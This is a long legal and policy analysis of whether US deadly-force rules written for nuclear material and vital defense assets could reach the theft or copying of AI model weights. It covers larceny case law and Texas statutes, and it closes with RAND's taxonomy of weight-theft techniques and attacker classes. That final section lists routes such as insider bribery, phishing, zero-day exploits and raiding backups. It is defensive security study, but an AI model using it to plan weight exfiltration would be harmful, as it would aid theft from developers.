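# Deadly force against theft and AI model weights that can be copied

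## What are model weights, and when may guards kill to stop a theft?

Model weights are the numbers an artificial intelligence model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of these numbers. Training adjusts the numbers step by step until the program's output fits the training data, and the developer saves the list as a set of files. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware and software can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

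In the United States, a few federal rules let guards use deadly force, meaning force likely to cause death or serious bodily harm, to stop the theft of certain property. The government wrote those rules for nuclear weapons, plutonium and other things that a thief must carry away. Some writers call for guarding AI laboratories like nuclear sites, but no public rule or official designation extends this authority to model weights. Whether the reasoning behind the nuclear rules could apply to a file depends on what weights are and what the rules require.

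### Weights as files

A model with one trillion weights takes up one terabyte if each weight is stored in one byte, or two terabytes if each is stored in two. A portable drive that fits in a shirt pocket can hold that much.

Making the files is far harder than copying them. A developer of a leading model runs tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, using data and methods that took years to assemble. Someone who copies the files skips all of this work and escapes the developer's control. A company that offers its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but nobody can do this to a person who runs a stolen copy on his own machines. The developer cannot recall the copy, and the person who has it can train the model further to remove the refusals its developer built in.

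A model's weights are stored in many places at once. During training, the system regularly saves snapshots so that a hardware failure doesn't erase weeks of work. The finished weights go to storage servers, with backups often kept in another building or region. To answer users, operators load the weights into the memory of accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. A trillion weights are too many for one chip, so operators split them across several, and a popular model needs many such groups of chips. These groups may be in data centers in different regions, some owned by cloud companies rather than the developer. Research staff may keep further versions for experiments. A thief needs only one complete copy, from any of these places. A kilogram of plutonium, by contrast, is in only one place at a time, and its theft leaves a gap in the inventory.

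### The ordinary rule on deadly force

As a rule, guards may kill only to protect life, not property. The Department of Defense's *Arming and the Use of Force* (2016), better known as Directive 5210.56, allows deadly force only when a guard reasonably believes that a person poses an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm, or when one of a few special circumstances applies. It lets guards use lesser force to prevent the destruction of the department's property. The department cites "the paramount value of all human life" as its reason for limiting deadly force.

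The Supreme Court applied a similar idea to the police in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). It held that an officer may not shoot a fleeing suspect unless the officer has probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious physical injury. The suspect in that case was an unarmed teenager running from a burglary.

State law determines when private guards may kill to stop a theft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, sent an industry association pages from its own study for Congress, which found that no general federal statute governs the use of force. According to the study, a person may use only the force reasonably necessary to protect himself or others. Some states also allow force against someone who is unlawfully entering or carrying away property, but others do not, and a state that allows force does not necessarily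 allow lethal force. Texas is unusual in letting a person use deadly force, under several conditions, to stop a theft at night of "tangible, movable property" (Penal Code, section 9.42). That phrase fits a stolen server better than a copied file.

### The Defense Department's exceptions

Directive 5210.56 names two classes of property whose "actual theft or sabotage" guards may prevent with deadly force.

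One class is assets that the President designates as vital to national security. The President must first determine both that their theft or sabotage would seriously jeopardize a national defense mission and that it would create an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm. The Department of Defense's examples include nuclear weapons, nuclear command and control facilities, and special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium, from which nuclear weapons can be made). They also include designated restricted areas that contain strategic operational assets, sensitive codes or special access programs, which are secret programs with extra limits on who may know of them.

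Sensitive codes are information, which makes them the directive's closest example to model weights. On a close reading, though, the asset is the restricted area that contains the codes, a place with a boundary that someone has to cross. The definition also covers property the Defense Department does not own, so a President could in principle designate a private company's weights if he made both findings.

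Designation is formal, and the services keep track of it. Under the Department of the Navy's *SECNAVINST 5500.37* (2019), an asset must be specifically designated as vital to national security to qualify, and named senior officials and commanders maintain current lists of the Navy's own designated assets. A guard or local commander cannot decide during an incident that an asset qualifies.

For the other class, inherently dangerous property, the commander on the scene does decide what qualifies, based on whether the property would create an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm in the hands of an unauthorized person. The department's examples are portable missiles, rockets, arms, ammunition, explosives, chemical agents, dangerous biological agents and toxins, and, again, special nuclear material. The list is open-ended, but most of the items on it can kill soon after a thief gets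 hold of them, with little or no further work.

Much then depends on the word "imminent", which the department has defined as a level of certainty that something is ready to happen, "more likely tied to circumstances rather than a fixed period of time". An advocate of guarding weights with deadly force could cite that definition, since it sets no deadline in hours or days. But the harm must still be ready to happen, and a general expectation that a stolen model will one day help somebody do harm seems to fall short of that.

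A separate clause lets guards use deadly force to prevent the sabotage or destruction of national critical infrastructure, but it doesn't cover theft. This infrastructure consists of public utilities and similar facilities that the President has designated because damage to them would create an imminent threat to life. If a President designated a large data center, guards could shoot to stop someone from blowing it up, but the clause would give them no new authority against someone copying files inside.

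The directive does not list the theft of classified information in itself as a reason for deadly force either, though it allows the department to arm people whose duty is to safeguard classified information and systems. The Army once wrote a broader rule. Its *Deadly force* section in the Code of Federal Regulations permits deadly force to prevent theft or espionage aimed at "property or information" that a commander or other competent authority has specified as vital to national security. This wording shows that officials have at some point considered protecting information a reason to kill, but it is doubtful that it could support a shooting today. The Army is subject to the directive, which has a provision for the heads of the services to tighten its limits but none for them to loosen those limits.

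Even when protecting designated property, a guard should use lesser force if he could reasonably expect it to achieve the same result without unreasonably increasing the danger to himself or others. He must give an oral warning if the situation permits, and he may not fire warning shots on land in the United States.

The directive applies to military personnel, the department's civilian employees, and contractors whose contract with the department requires them to carry a firearm. It does not cover a security company that works for an AI developer. So a presidential designation of a company's weights would change little about what its guards may do, unless the Defense Department supplied or hired them.

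These rules remain current. The Department of War's *DoW Directives*, the official list under the department's new name, still showed the 2016 directive in August 2026, with one administrative change from 2020. Secretary Pete Hegseth's 2026 memorandum, which the department announced in *Hegseth Authorizes Off-Duty Service Members to Carry Private Firearms on Installations*, covers a separate matter, private weapons for personal protection.

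### The Energy Department's nuclear guards

The Department of Energy runs the laboratories and plants that design, build and maintain American nuclear weapons. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 1047.7, governs when its guards may use deadly force. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, a guard may do so only in "extreme necessity", when every milder method has failed or cannot reasonably be tried, and only if one of five listed circumstances also applies.

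The list begins with self-defense and the prevention of serious offenses against people. The next entry allows a guard to use deadly force when it reasonably appears necessary to keep someone from stealing, sabotaging or gaining "unauthorized control" of a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device. The entry after that applies the same rule to special nuclear material, but only if the material comes from an area of a fixed site, or from a shipment, where the guard knows or reasonably believes that Category II or greater quantities are present. The categories rank nuclear material by how much there is and how useful it would be for a weapon, with Category I the highest.

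This threshold applies to the place or the shipment, so a guard who sees someone leaving a plutonium vault with a bag does not have to estimate how many grams are in it. Below Category II, guards do not have the special permission, even if the material is expensive, illegal to possess and harmful to handle. The department evidently based the threshold on what someone could do with the material.

The last of the five circumstances concerns arrest and escape. A guard may use deadly force when it reasonably appears necessary to apprehend someone he reasonably believes has committed one of the offenses above. In a footnote, the department says it considers these offenses "to pose a significant threat of death or serious bodily harm", which is close to the test in *Garner*. A man running away with plutonium may be unarmed and may threaten nobody within sight. Because the department treats the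 theft itself as a threat to life, he still falls under the ordinary rule, while an ordinary burglar would fall outside it. On this view, the nuclear exception rests more on a judgment that this kind of property endangers a great many people once stolen than on a license to kill for property.

Could anyone make the same judgment about information? The Energy Department's guards already protect it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers* applies to department and contractor guards who carry arms under section 161.k of the Atomic Energy Act, and they protect classified matter as well as weapons and nuclear material. Yet classified matter is not among the grounds for deadly force. It more or less was under a rule of December 1974, which is included in papers that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent out in 1980. In that rule,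 the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of both agencies, promised to support guards who used firearms against the actual or attempted "theft or compromise of classified information or material" if lesser means would not suffice. If the Energy Department kept classified weights at one of its laboratories today, its guards would protect them under a rule that does not list their theft as a ground for deadly force.

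### Whether value is enough

The Energy Department also guards the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of crude oil. The reserve can hold more than 700 million barrels in underground salt caverns near the Gulf of Mexico. Losing the oil would cost many billions of dollars and could hurt the country badly in a supply crisis.

The reserve's guards nonetheless have no authority to kill to protect it. A separate part of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers* (1991), covers the department's employees and contractors there. Section 1049.7 allows deadly force only where an officer reasonably believes it necessary to protect himself, or people in or upon the reserve, from an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm. The section does not mention the oil, the pipelines or the pumps.

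The section seems to omit theft and sabotage because the department reserves its exceptions for property that could kill people in the wrong hands, and economic or even strategic value does not qualify. The difficulty of stealing a cavern of crude oil may partly explain why the drafters left out theft, but it does not explain why they left out sabotage, which is quite feasible at an oil facility and which the nuclear rule covers along with theft.

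The most familiar argument for guarding weights closely is based on their value, both what they cost to train and what a rival company or country would gain from having them. Under the standard the department applies to its oil, that value does not justify deadly force. An argument for deadly force would have to rest on the deaths that stolen weights could cause.

### Private guards at nuclear plants

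Civilian nuclear companies employ their own guards, some of whom protect material that could be used to build a bomb. These guards are the closest existing parallel to private guards at an AI company, and they have weaker legal authority to use deadly force than federal guards do.

The principal guidance is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Use of Deadly Force by Licensee Guards to Prevent Theft* (1988), known as Generic Letter 88-19. The commission's staff addressed it to fuel-cycle companies that hold or ship a formula quantity of strategic special nuclear material, which means plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium enriched to at least 20 percent in the isotope uranium-235. FindLaw gives the formula, in grams:

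quantity = uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)

A total of 5,000 grams or more counts as a formula quantity. Two kilograms of plutonium are enough.

The letter opens from the ordinary rule. A guard may use deadly force when he could reasonably believe it necessary to counter an immediate threat of death or severe injury to himself, to others in the facility or to members of the public. The staff then described five situations that would meet this standard:

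- a determined violent assault on a facility or a transport;
- visibly armed intruders who have entered the protected area covertly and are trying to break into the areas that hold the material;
- intruders, possibly without firearms, who are placing explosives near a vault or building that holds it;
- visibly armed intruders who enter the protected area;
- visibly armed people who stop, or try to stop, a vehicle carrying it.

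In every case except the violent assault, the intruders must also have ignored warnings. Guards in these situations do not have to leave cover or wait for the intruders to fire first.

The letter is about theft, but all five of its situations involve a violent assault, visible arms or explosives. None covers an employee who quietly walks out with plutonium under his coat. The staff wrote of "at least" five conditions, so there may be others, and a guard might argue that the plutonium itself threatened the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's earlier papers offer little support for that argument. In its study for Congress, the commission thought authority to use deadly force "unlikely" where apparently unarmed people were suspected only of having plutonium without permission. When it proposed stronger security rules in 1978, it told companies that guards could use force in proportion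 to the force directed at them, and that a guard facing an intruder who used none had no reason to use any.

The Atomic Energy Commission had been less cautious in early guidance that survives among the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's documents. It wanted guards to be ready "to use their firearms rather than permit the theft" of special nuclear material. The staff described its 1988 position as strengthened but did not bring back that earlier instruction.

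The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave similar advice in *Use of Deadly Force by Guards Protecting Nuclear Power Reactors* (1989), responding to companies that had expressed reservations about guards' authority to shoot. The document concerns radiological sabotage, a deliberate act that could expose the public to radiation. It lists four situations much like those in the 1988 letter but omits the one about vehicles. Neither document created a legal requirement or could protect a guard from prosecution in state court.

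Two guards protecting the same material can therefore be subject to different rules. A guard at an Energy Department vault may shoot an unarmed thief who is carrying out plutonium if nothing else will stop him. A guard at a licensed private plant has no such permission, and must be able to show that he reasonably believed someone's life was in immediate danger. The rules differ because the guards have different employers and legal authority, even though the plutonium is equally dangerous in both places.

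In 1980 the industry's association sought to close this gap by asking for a federal law that would let private guards carry out the commission's regulations on deadly force. The commission's chairman, John Ahearne, replied that the need for expanded legal protection had not been clearly established.

A guard at a commercial data center has less legal authority to rely on than either of them. He has no Energy Department commission, no Defense Department contract and no letter from the nuclear regulator, so he falls under the law of the state where he works. His employer cannot improve his legal position by writing a stricter policy. As the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told nuclear companies in its 1978 proposal, the decision to use force belongs to the guard, and in a civilian setting the justification has to rest on his own reasonable belief. According to the commission's study, a police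 officer who uses force to arrest someone is protected if he reasonably believed that a felony had taken place, but a private guard is not protected if it turns out that there was no felony. That rule is hard to work under at a data center, where a theft of files and a routine maintenance job may look alike from the doorway.

### What the rules take for granted

These texts were written with particular thefts in mind, and they rely on assumptions about those thefts that they don't always state. Five of these assumptions matter for model weights.

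1. The thief removes the thing. The Energy Department's rule speaks of theft "from an area of a fixed site or from a shipment", and stopping the thief keeps the material where it belongs. The phrase "unauthorized control" stretches a little further, to someone who seizes a weapon without carrying it off. Whether copying a file counts as theft at all is a question the texts leave open.

2. The thief is present. Guards intercept intruders, call on them to halt and, if all else fails, shoot at them. Each of these needs a person within sight or earshot.

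3. Guards can arrive in time. Except where a guard is pursuing a fugitive, the rules justify deadly force as a way to prevent a theft, and a theft that is over before anyone reaches the room is past preventing. Vaults, fences and sheer weight slow down a thief who wants plutonium.

4. The harm is imminent. Both of the Defense Department's definitions require it, and the Energy Department's footnote treats nuclear theft as a significant threat to life in its own right. Neither department has published a comparable judgment about a stolen AI model, which does nothing until someone finds the hardware to run it and a use to put it to.

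5. No lesser means would do. The Energy Department makes this a condition of every shot, and the Defense Department requires lesser force wherever it could reasonably be expected to work. At a vault door the lesser means are locks, alarms, shouted orders and physical restraint. The operator of a computer network has others, among them cutting the connection.

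## Is copying weights a theft under these rules?

The Defense Department and the Energy Department let guards kill to prevent certain thefts, but neither department's rule defines theft. Someone who copies a model's weights and leaves the original files in place has probably not committed theft in the traditional sense. Legislatures have made that kind of copying a serious crime, though mostly by creating new offenses. A person could therefore go to prison for copying weights without having committed the kind of theft that the deadly-force rules cover.

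### Larceny and the missing loss

Larceny, the traditional theft crime, is taking and carrying away another person's property without consent, intending to deprive the owner of it permanently. A thief takes a thing by getting physical possession of it and carries it away by moving it, even a few inches. This deprives the owner because he no longer has it.

Copying weights fits this definition badly. The copier creates a new set of files on his own drive. The developer loses the power to decide who else may use the model, which may be worth more than all the hardware in the building, but it still possesses its original files and can go on running the model and selling access to it.

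New York's lawmakers noticed the same gap with blueprints. *People v. Aleynikov* (2018), a New York Court of Appeals decision, recounts how a state commission explained it in 1967. Someone who stole the blueprints of a secret process committed larceny, but someone who secretly photographed them and left the originals in place did not, because he was not stealing "property". The legislature responded by creating a separate crime, unlawful use of secret scientific material, which covers making a tangible copy of such material by writing, photographing, drawing or "mechanically or electronically reproducing" it.

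### How courts have treated copied information

In *Oxford v Moss* (1978), a student at the University of Liverpool got hold of an examination paper before the examination. He meant to return the paper, which made it hard to charge him with stealing it, so the prosecutor charged him with stealing the confidential information on it. An English court held that this information was not property under the Theft Act 1968, even though the Act's definition of property includes intangible property.

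The Supreme Court of Canada reached a similar result in *R v Stewart* (1988). A union wanted to recruit the staff of a Toronto hotel, which kept its employees' names, addresses and telephone numbers confidential. Prosecutors charged Stewart, a consultant, with counselling theft after he offered a hotel security guard money to copy them. The court held that confidential information was not property for the purposes of theft. It also reasoned that someone who memorizes or copies information does not deprive its owner of its use or possession. The hotel would have lost only the list's confidentiality, which the judges did not think a thief could take. They left any change in the law to Parliament.

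Much of the argument in the United States has concerned the National Stolen Property Act, which makes it a crime to move stolen "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money" worth $5,000 or more across state lines. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to apply the Act to a man who had sold bootleg Elvis Presley records. He had infringed copyrights in the songs, but the records were not stolen goods. The court reasoned that an infringer does not take physical control of a copyright or wholly deprive its owner of its use. The case is an imperfect guide to weights because it involved published music rather than secrets, and because the justices relied partly on the detailed penalties that Congress had written into copyright law.

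The prosecutions of Sergey Aleynikov are much closer to a theft of weights. Aleynikov wrote high-frequency trading software at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. On his last day, in June 2009, he encrypted more than 500,000 lines of the bank's source code and uploaded them to a server in Germany that the bank's web filters had failed to block. He later downloaded the code at home and took parts of it to a meeting with his new employer in Chicago. Goldman's copy was intact, and its security staff did not discover the transfers until late June.

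A federal jury convicted Aleynikov, and the trial judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison. The Second Circuit threw out the convictions in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012). Relying on *Dowling*, the judges held that the code was purely intangible when he took it, so he had not stolen any "goods". Storing it later on a laptop and a flash drive did not make it stolen goods. Goldman could also still use its code. The judges accepted that code worth stealing will nearly always be worth far more than the object it is stored on, but they declined to "stretch or update statutory words" to suit the digital age.

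The Second Circuit did not decide how it would have ruled if Aleynikov had taken the code on one of Goldman's own discs or thumb drives. It soon heard a related case. Samarth Agrawal, an employee of the bank Société Générale, had printed out its trading code at the office and taken the pages home. He argued that the Aleynikov ruling protected him too, but the court affirmed his convictions in *United States v. Agrawal* because the paper he took was a physical good.

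Under the Second Circuit's reading of the stolen-property law, an insider who takes a backup drive holding a developer's weights would violate it, but one who uploads the same weights to a server abroad would not. The upload may harm the developer more, because a missing drive is easier to notice than a copy.

New York then prosecuted Aleynikov under its 1967 law. A jury found him guilty on one count, but the trial judge set the verdict aside because he had never put the code on paper or anything else a person could touch. The New York Court of Appeals upheld the conviction. It reasoned that the code itself might be intangible, but the copy he had made on the German server physically changed the hard drive and took up space there.

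Aleynikov also argued that he had not meant to deprive Goldman of its code, which the bank had gone on using. The judges replied that the law required an intent to "appropriate" the use of the code, and that a person can appropriate something by taking permanent control of its use without depriving anyone else of it. New York's larceny statute accepts an intent either to deprive or to appropriate. A copier could not escape a larceny charge merely by pointing out that the owner still had the original, but the prosecutor would have to prove that the copier had taken, obtained or withheld property from its owner. The legislature wrote the 1967 law because photographing a document did not meet that requirement.

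Civil courts have been readier to treat data as property. In an earlier New York case, *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), an insurance company took back a computer system it had leased to one of its agents, and he could no longer reach his customer records. The court allowed him to sue for conversion, the civil wrong of interfering with someone else's property. But the agent had lost his data, whereas a developer whose weights are copied still has them unless the intruder also erases every original.

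### Laws that name copying

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 avoids most of these difficulties. It punishes stealing or carrying away a trade secret, and separately punishes copying, photographing, downloading, uploading or transmitting one without authorization. Prosecutors do not have to show that the owner lost the original. One section covers people who intend or know that the offense will benefit a foreign government or its agents, and the Second Circuit noted that its maximum sentence is 15 years. Another covers commercial theft. Weights that a developer keeps secret and earns money from would almost certainly qualify as a trade secret.

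Aleynikov also escaped conviction under the commercial section, but for a reason that had little to do with copying. The section then covered only secrets related to a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce, and Goldman had built its trading system for its own use. In December 2012, Congress amended the section to cover products and services used or intended for use in commerce. The new wording clearly covers a company that sells access to its model over the internet.

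This Act sets prison terms and fines. It gives guards no power to use force, and the Defense Department's directive does not borrow its definitions. Someone could still cite it to argue that the deadly-force rules should treat copying as theft, because Congress headed the commercial section "Theft of trade secrets" and put downloading and uploading under that heading. But Congress listed copying separately from stealing, which would have been unnecessary if everyone already understood stealing to include copying.

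### "Actual theft" in the Defense Department's directive

In Directive 5210.56, the exceptions for vital assets and inherently dangerous property both depend on an "actual theft or sabotage". The directive's glossary defines "armed", "carry" and "imminent", but not "theft". That leaves guards with its ordinary meaning, which is broader than the legal meaning of larceny. People commonly speak of stolen passwords and data theft even when the victim still has the passwords and data.

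The directive's examples offer better support for including copies. The vital assets include restricted areas that contain "sensitive codes" or special access programs. A spy enters such an area for information, and he may do more damage by photographing a page of codes than by taking it, because nobody will know to change the codes. If theft excluded copying, a guard could shoot a spy who took the page but not one who photographed it and put it back. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted that result. The same reasoning would apply to weights inside a designated area.

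An older edition of the directive supported this reading more strongly. The Department of the Army's *Carrying of Firearms and Use of Force for Law Enforcement and Security* (Army Regulation 190-14, 1993) reprints the 1992 edition, which let officials designate an asset as vital only if its "loss, damage, or compromise" would seriously jeopardize a national defense mission. In security work, a secret is compromised when it reaches someone who should not have it, even if nothing goes missing. But the 1992 edition still allowed guards to use deadly force only against "actual theft or sabotage". The present edition requires the President to consider the effects of theft or sabotage, and its definition no longer includes "compromise", the word that best described copying. The department may have removed the word only to tidy the text.

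The Army's old rule, 32 CFR 632.4, was much more explicit. The Department of the Army's *Use of Force by Personnel Engaged in Law Enforcement and Security Duties* (2017) is an official printing of the rule, which dates from 1983. It allowed deadly force, as a last resort, against:

- threatened theft, damage or espionage aimed at property or information that a commander or other competent authority had specified as vital to national security;
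- actual theft, damage or espionage aimed at property or information that was not vital but was "substantially important to national security";
- the escape of someone whose unauthorized presence near vital property or information was a reasonable threat of theft, sabotage or espionage.

This wording would have allowed a guard to shoot someone to stop him from photographing a document, and it almost certainly would have covered copying a file of designated weights.

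The Army removed the rule on May 29, 2018, in the Department of the Army's notice of the same title (2018), which described it as internal policy that did not need to be in the Code of Federal Regulations. The notice referred readers to Army Regulation 190-14, which by 1993 already limited deadly force over vital assets to "actual theft or sabotage", with no mention of espionage or information. The Army therefore had two published rules for about 25 years, and its internal regulation was the narrower one.

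The old rule supports using deadly force to protect model weights less than it first appears to. The Army's drafters listed "espionage" next to "theft" to cover spying, which suggests they thought "theft" alone would not cover it. Later drafters left out "espionage".

The narrower reading of "actual theft" seems more likely to be right when copying leaves nothing missing. The judges in *Dowling* and the federal Aleynikov case read "stolen" narrowly because a broader reading would have sent people to prison for conduct that Congress had not clearly made criminal. Courts have at least as much reason for care when a broader reading would let a guard kill someone.

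The argument from the examples is still serious, and a military guard might rely on it after a shooting. The directive takes its definition of "reasonable" from *Graham v. Connor* (1989), in which the Supreme Court told judges to assess force by what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done. If a President had designated the area and the guard's orders described copying as theft, a court might well find it reasonable that he understood "theft" to include copying. He would still have to meet the directive's other limits, including its preference for lesser force.

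### Classified matter at the Energy Department

The Energy Department's rule is clearer. The department's guards protect classified matter, but stealing it is not one of the rule's listed grounds for deadly force.

The drafters considered crimes involving information. The same regulations, 10 CFR Part 1047, let guards arrest people without a warrant for illegally communicating, receiving or tampering with Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act's category for information on subjects such as nuclear weapon design. Because these crimes are felonies, a guard can make an arrest without seeing the offense if he has reasonable grounds to believe the person committed it. Those grounds might include a reliable report from whoever monitors the network. He can also arrest someone for the lesser offense of unlawfully photographing one of the department's sites, but only if it happens in his presence.

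A guard making such an arrest may use reasonable and necessary physical force. He may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if the offense is listed in the deadly-force section, and illegally communicating Restricted Data is not. A guard could therefore arrest a person running from a laboratory with a drive full of weapon designs, but could not shoot him merely to stop the designs from getting out.

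The section allows guards to prevent "unauthorized control" as well as theft. That phrase could describe copying fairly well, since someone who runs a stolen copy of a model controls it without authorization. But it applies only to nuclear weapons, nuclear explosive devices and special nuclear material, and a file of weights is none of these, even on a broad reading.

### A stolen server and a copied file in Texas

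A private guard at a Texas data center would look first to section 9.42 of the Texas Penal Code, *Deadly Force to Protect Property* (2023), which covers "land or tangible, movable property". It builds on section 9.41, which lets a person in lawful possession of such property use force when he reasonably believes it is immediately necessary to stop a trespass on the land or unlawful interference with the property. A hired guard can rely on both sections because section 9.43, *Protection of Third Person's Property*, lets him protect someone else's property where he could have protected his own, provided he reasonably believes that the owner has asked him to or that he has a legal duty to.

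Suppose the guard finds a man wheeling a server toward the loading dock at two in the morning. The server is tangible and movable, and section 9.42 covers theft during the nighttime. The guard may shoot only if he reasonably believes that deadly force is immediately necessary to prevent the theft, or to stop the man from escaping with the server immediately after it. The law does not justify shooting if he can simply lock the dock. He must also reasonably believe either that there is no other way to protect or recover the server, or that using lesser force would expose him or someone else to a substantial risk of death or serious injury.

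During the day, theft alone would not be enough to justify deadly force, though robbery or burglary would. *H.B. No. 3553*, a 2025 bill by State Representative Spiller, proposed to strike "during the nighttime" from the section so that theft at any hour would count. It left the words "tangible, movable property" unchanged.

Suppose the guard instead finds a technician, who is allowed to be in the building, copying the weights onto his own drive. The technician is not taking or damaging the servers. The company's interest is in the weights, which are not tangible, movable property in any ordinary sense. The guard can order the technician to stop, and he can pull out the drive and call the police, but section 9.42 does not let him shoot to protect the weights.

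The omission looks deliberate. Chapter 31 of the same code, which covers theft, defines property to include "tangible or intangible personal property", so the drafters knew how to cover intangible things. The chapter also makes it a felony to copy an article representing a trade secret without the owner's consent. A prosecutor might persuade a jury that the technician had committed theft by arguing that the weights lost most of their value to the company once they were no longer secret. That would not help the guard's defense, because the sections on deadly force protect a narrower class of property than the theft law does.

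The guard's lawyer could cite the New York judges who held that a copy on a hard drive is tangible, but the argument would probably fail. Those judges were interpreting a different statute, about making copies, and here the copy is on the technician's own drive. If the technician had used one of the company's drives and was leaving with it, the guard would be in the same position as with the server. He would be protecting an object worth perhaps a hundred dollars, and the law would treat him as if the drive were blank.

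An outsider who breaks in to copy the weights is a harder case. In Texas, a person commits burglary by entering a building closed to the public without the owner's consent, intending to commit a felony or theft. Copying a trade secret is a felony, so this intruder is probably a burglar, and section 9.42 covers burglary at any hour. The guard might then claim that he fired to protect the premises and equipment, and the legal status of the file would hardly matter. He would still have to meet the section's other conditions, and a jury might doubt that he was protecting the building. The claim also wouldn't apply to an employee with a valid badge or a hacker in another country.

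Section 9.21 of the Texas *Penal Code* mostly rules out a public duty defense for a guard who cannot rely on the property sections. Public duty justifies deadly force only when the person reasonably believes that a statute, not just an employer's security policy, specifically requires it, or when the force is used in the lawful conduct of war.

### Which rules could reach a copy

Of the current rules, only the directive could plausibly treat copying alone as a theft that justifies deadly force, and only if the President had designated the weights or the area that holds them. A commander could try to classify weights as inherently dangerous property without the President, but would still have to show that copying was theft. The Defense Department could settle whether copying counts by defining theft in the directive's glossary. To cover copying, the Energy Department would have to add a new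 category of property to its list, and Texas would have to change the phrase "tangible, movable property". No definition of theft would affect the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for private guards, because it depends on an immediate threat to someone's life.

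## By which routes can weights be stolen, and which of them pass a guard?

Most known techniques for stealing weights don't bring anyone to the building where the files are kept, so a guard there can't stop them. Several others rely on an employee with a valid badge. Only a few involve the kind of intruder the nuclear rules were written to stop.

### RAND's list of techniques

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, lists 38 "attack vectors", techniques that can bring an attacker closer to a model's weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. For most of the techniques, the researchers found evidence that somebody had used them against a real system, and for a few they relied on what the experts told them. A real theft usually combines several techniques.

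| RAND's category | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Planting a hidden weakness in encryption |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a copy with weaker protection |
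| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from hardware |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through a vendor that has access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

One of the seven physical techniques, access to "devices in other locations", happens away from the guarded site. In the other six, an outsider may have to enter it:

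- getting direct access to sensitive systems;
- planting a portable device;
- evading locks and checkpoints;
- defeating the protections built into the hardware;
- an armed break-in;
- a military takeover.

Those six make up about 16 percent of the list. That figure doesn't measure how often thieves would break in, because some techniques are far easier than others and thieves will choose whichever suits them.

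### What each class of attacker can do

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person for several days | $1,000 |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One skilled person for several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals for several months, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | $1 million |
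| 4. Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people for a year, with state infrastructure | $10 million |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years | $1 billion |

The experts rated how feasible each technique was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed a single operation against an average technology company with only standard protections. A technique succeeded if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if he never got them. The ratings also accounted for an attacker's willingness to take the risk, so armed guards could make the physical techniques less feasible by deterring people, but they wouldn't deter a hacker in another country.

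Eight of the 38 techniques scored 1 for all three weaker classes but higher for at least one of the two state classes. A company that worries about foreign intelligence services could not ignore those eight, as it could if it worried only about criminals and disgruntled staff.

RAND noted that even amateurs can send deceptive emails on an enormous scale, and that automated password guessing costs at most a few dollars per attack. Software flaws unknown to the maker sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, so a crime syndicate could afford some of them. RAND expected that only a few capable states could break the encryption schemes that most security systems rely on.

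The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, and they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. They disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, so the ratings are least certain for the techniques that might involve a guard.

### What later work has revised

Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 study, reprinted the list almost unchanged in a later essay. But in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he warned that AI models would increasingly help attackers with few resources. If he is right, the 2024 ratings are probably now too low for the weaker classes of attacker. He also wrote that no existing facility could make full use of the most advanced AI systems while defending them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state.

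RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from the theft of weights to the theft of ideas, meaning the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. It lists 44 techniques in the same nine categories. The physical category grew from seven techniques to nine and now includes removing devices and storage, and "shoulder surfing", or reading someone's screen over their shoulder. The human intelligence category grew from five to seven, and experts in the study's workshop consistently named it the most pressing threat.

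That ranking may not hold for weights, because an employee can't give away a trillion numbers in conversation as he could an idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated each technique for stealing ideas and left the 2024 ratings for weights unchanged, but some of their findings probably apply to both. The experts thought even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and compromised software suppliers, because those attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

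### When nobody comes to the door

Of the 38 techniques on the 2024 list, 27 normally do not involve a thief coming to the guarded site. These 27 include all the techniques in the first six categories of the table and in the supply chain category, plus physical access to devices kept elsewhere. This classification is rough because an attacker can combine techniques or carry out some of them in more than one way.

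In an ordinary network intrusion, the attacker gets into one machine or account and uses it to reach others until he finds a system that can read the weights. He may do all of this from another country. Lapsus$, a loosely organized group that included teenagers, got sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and other large companies without having to enter their premises. According to RAND, it did so largely by deceiving their employees.

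An attacker can also target a less protected copy of the weights. RAND warned that the security team may not know about every backup, training snapshot or research version. Attackers took Uber's user data from backups they found in a less secure environment. A developer that posts guards at its main data center could still lose the same weights from a server elsewhere.
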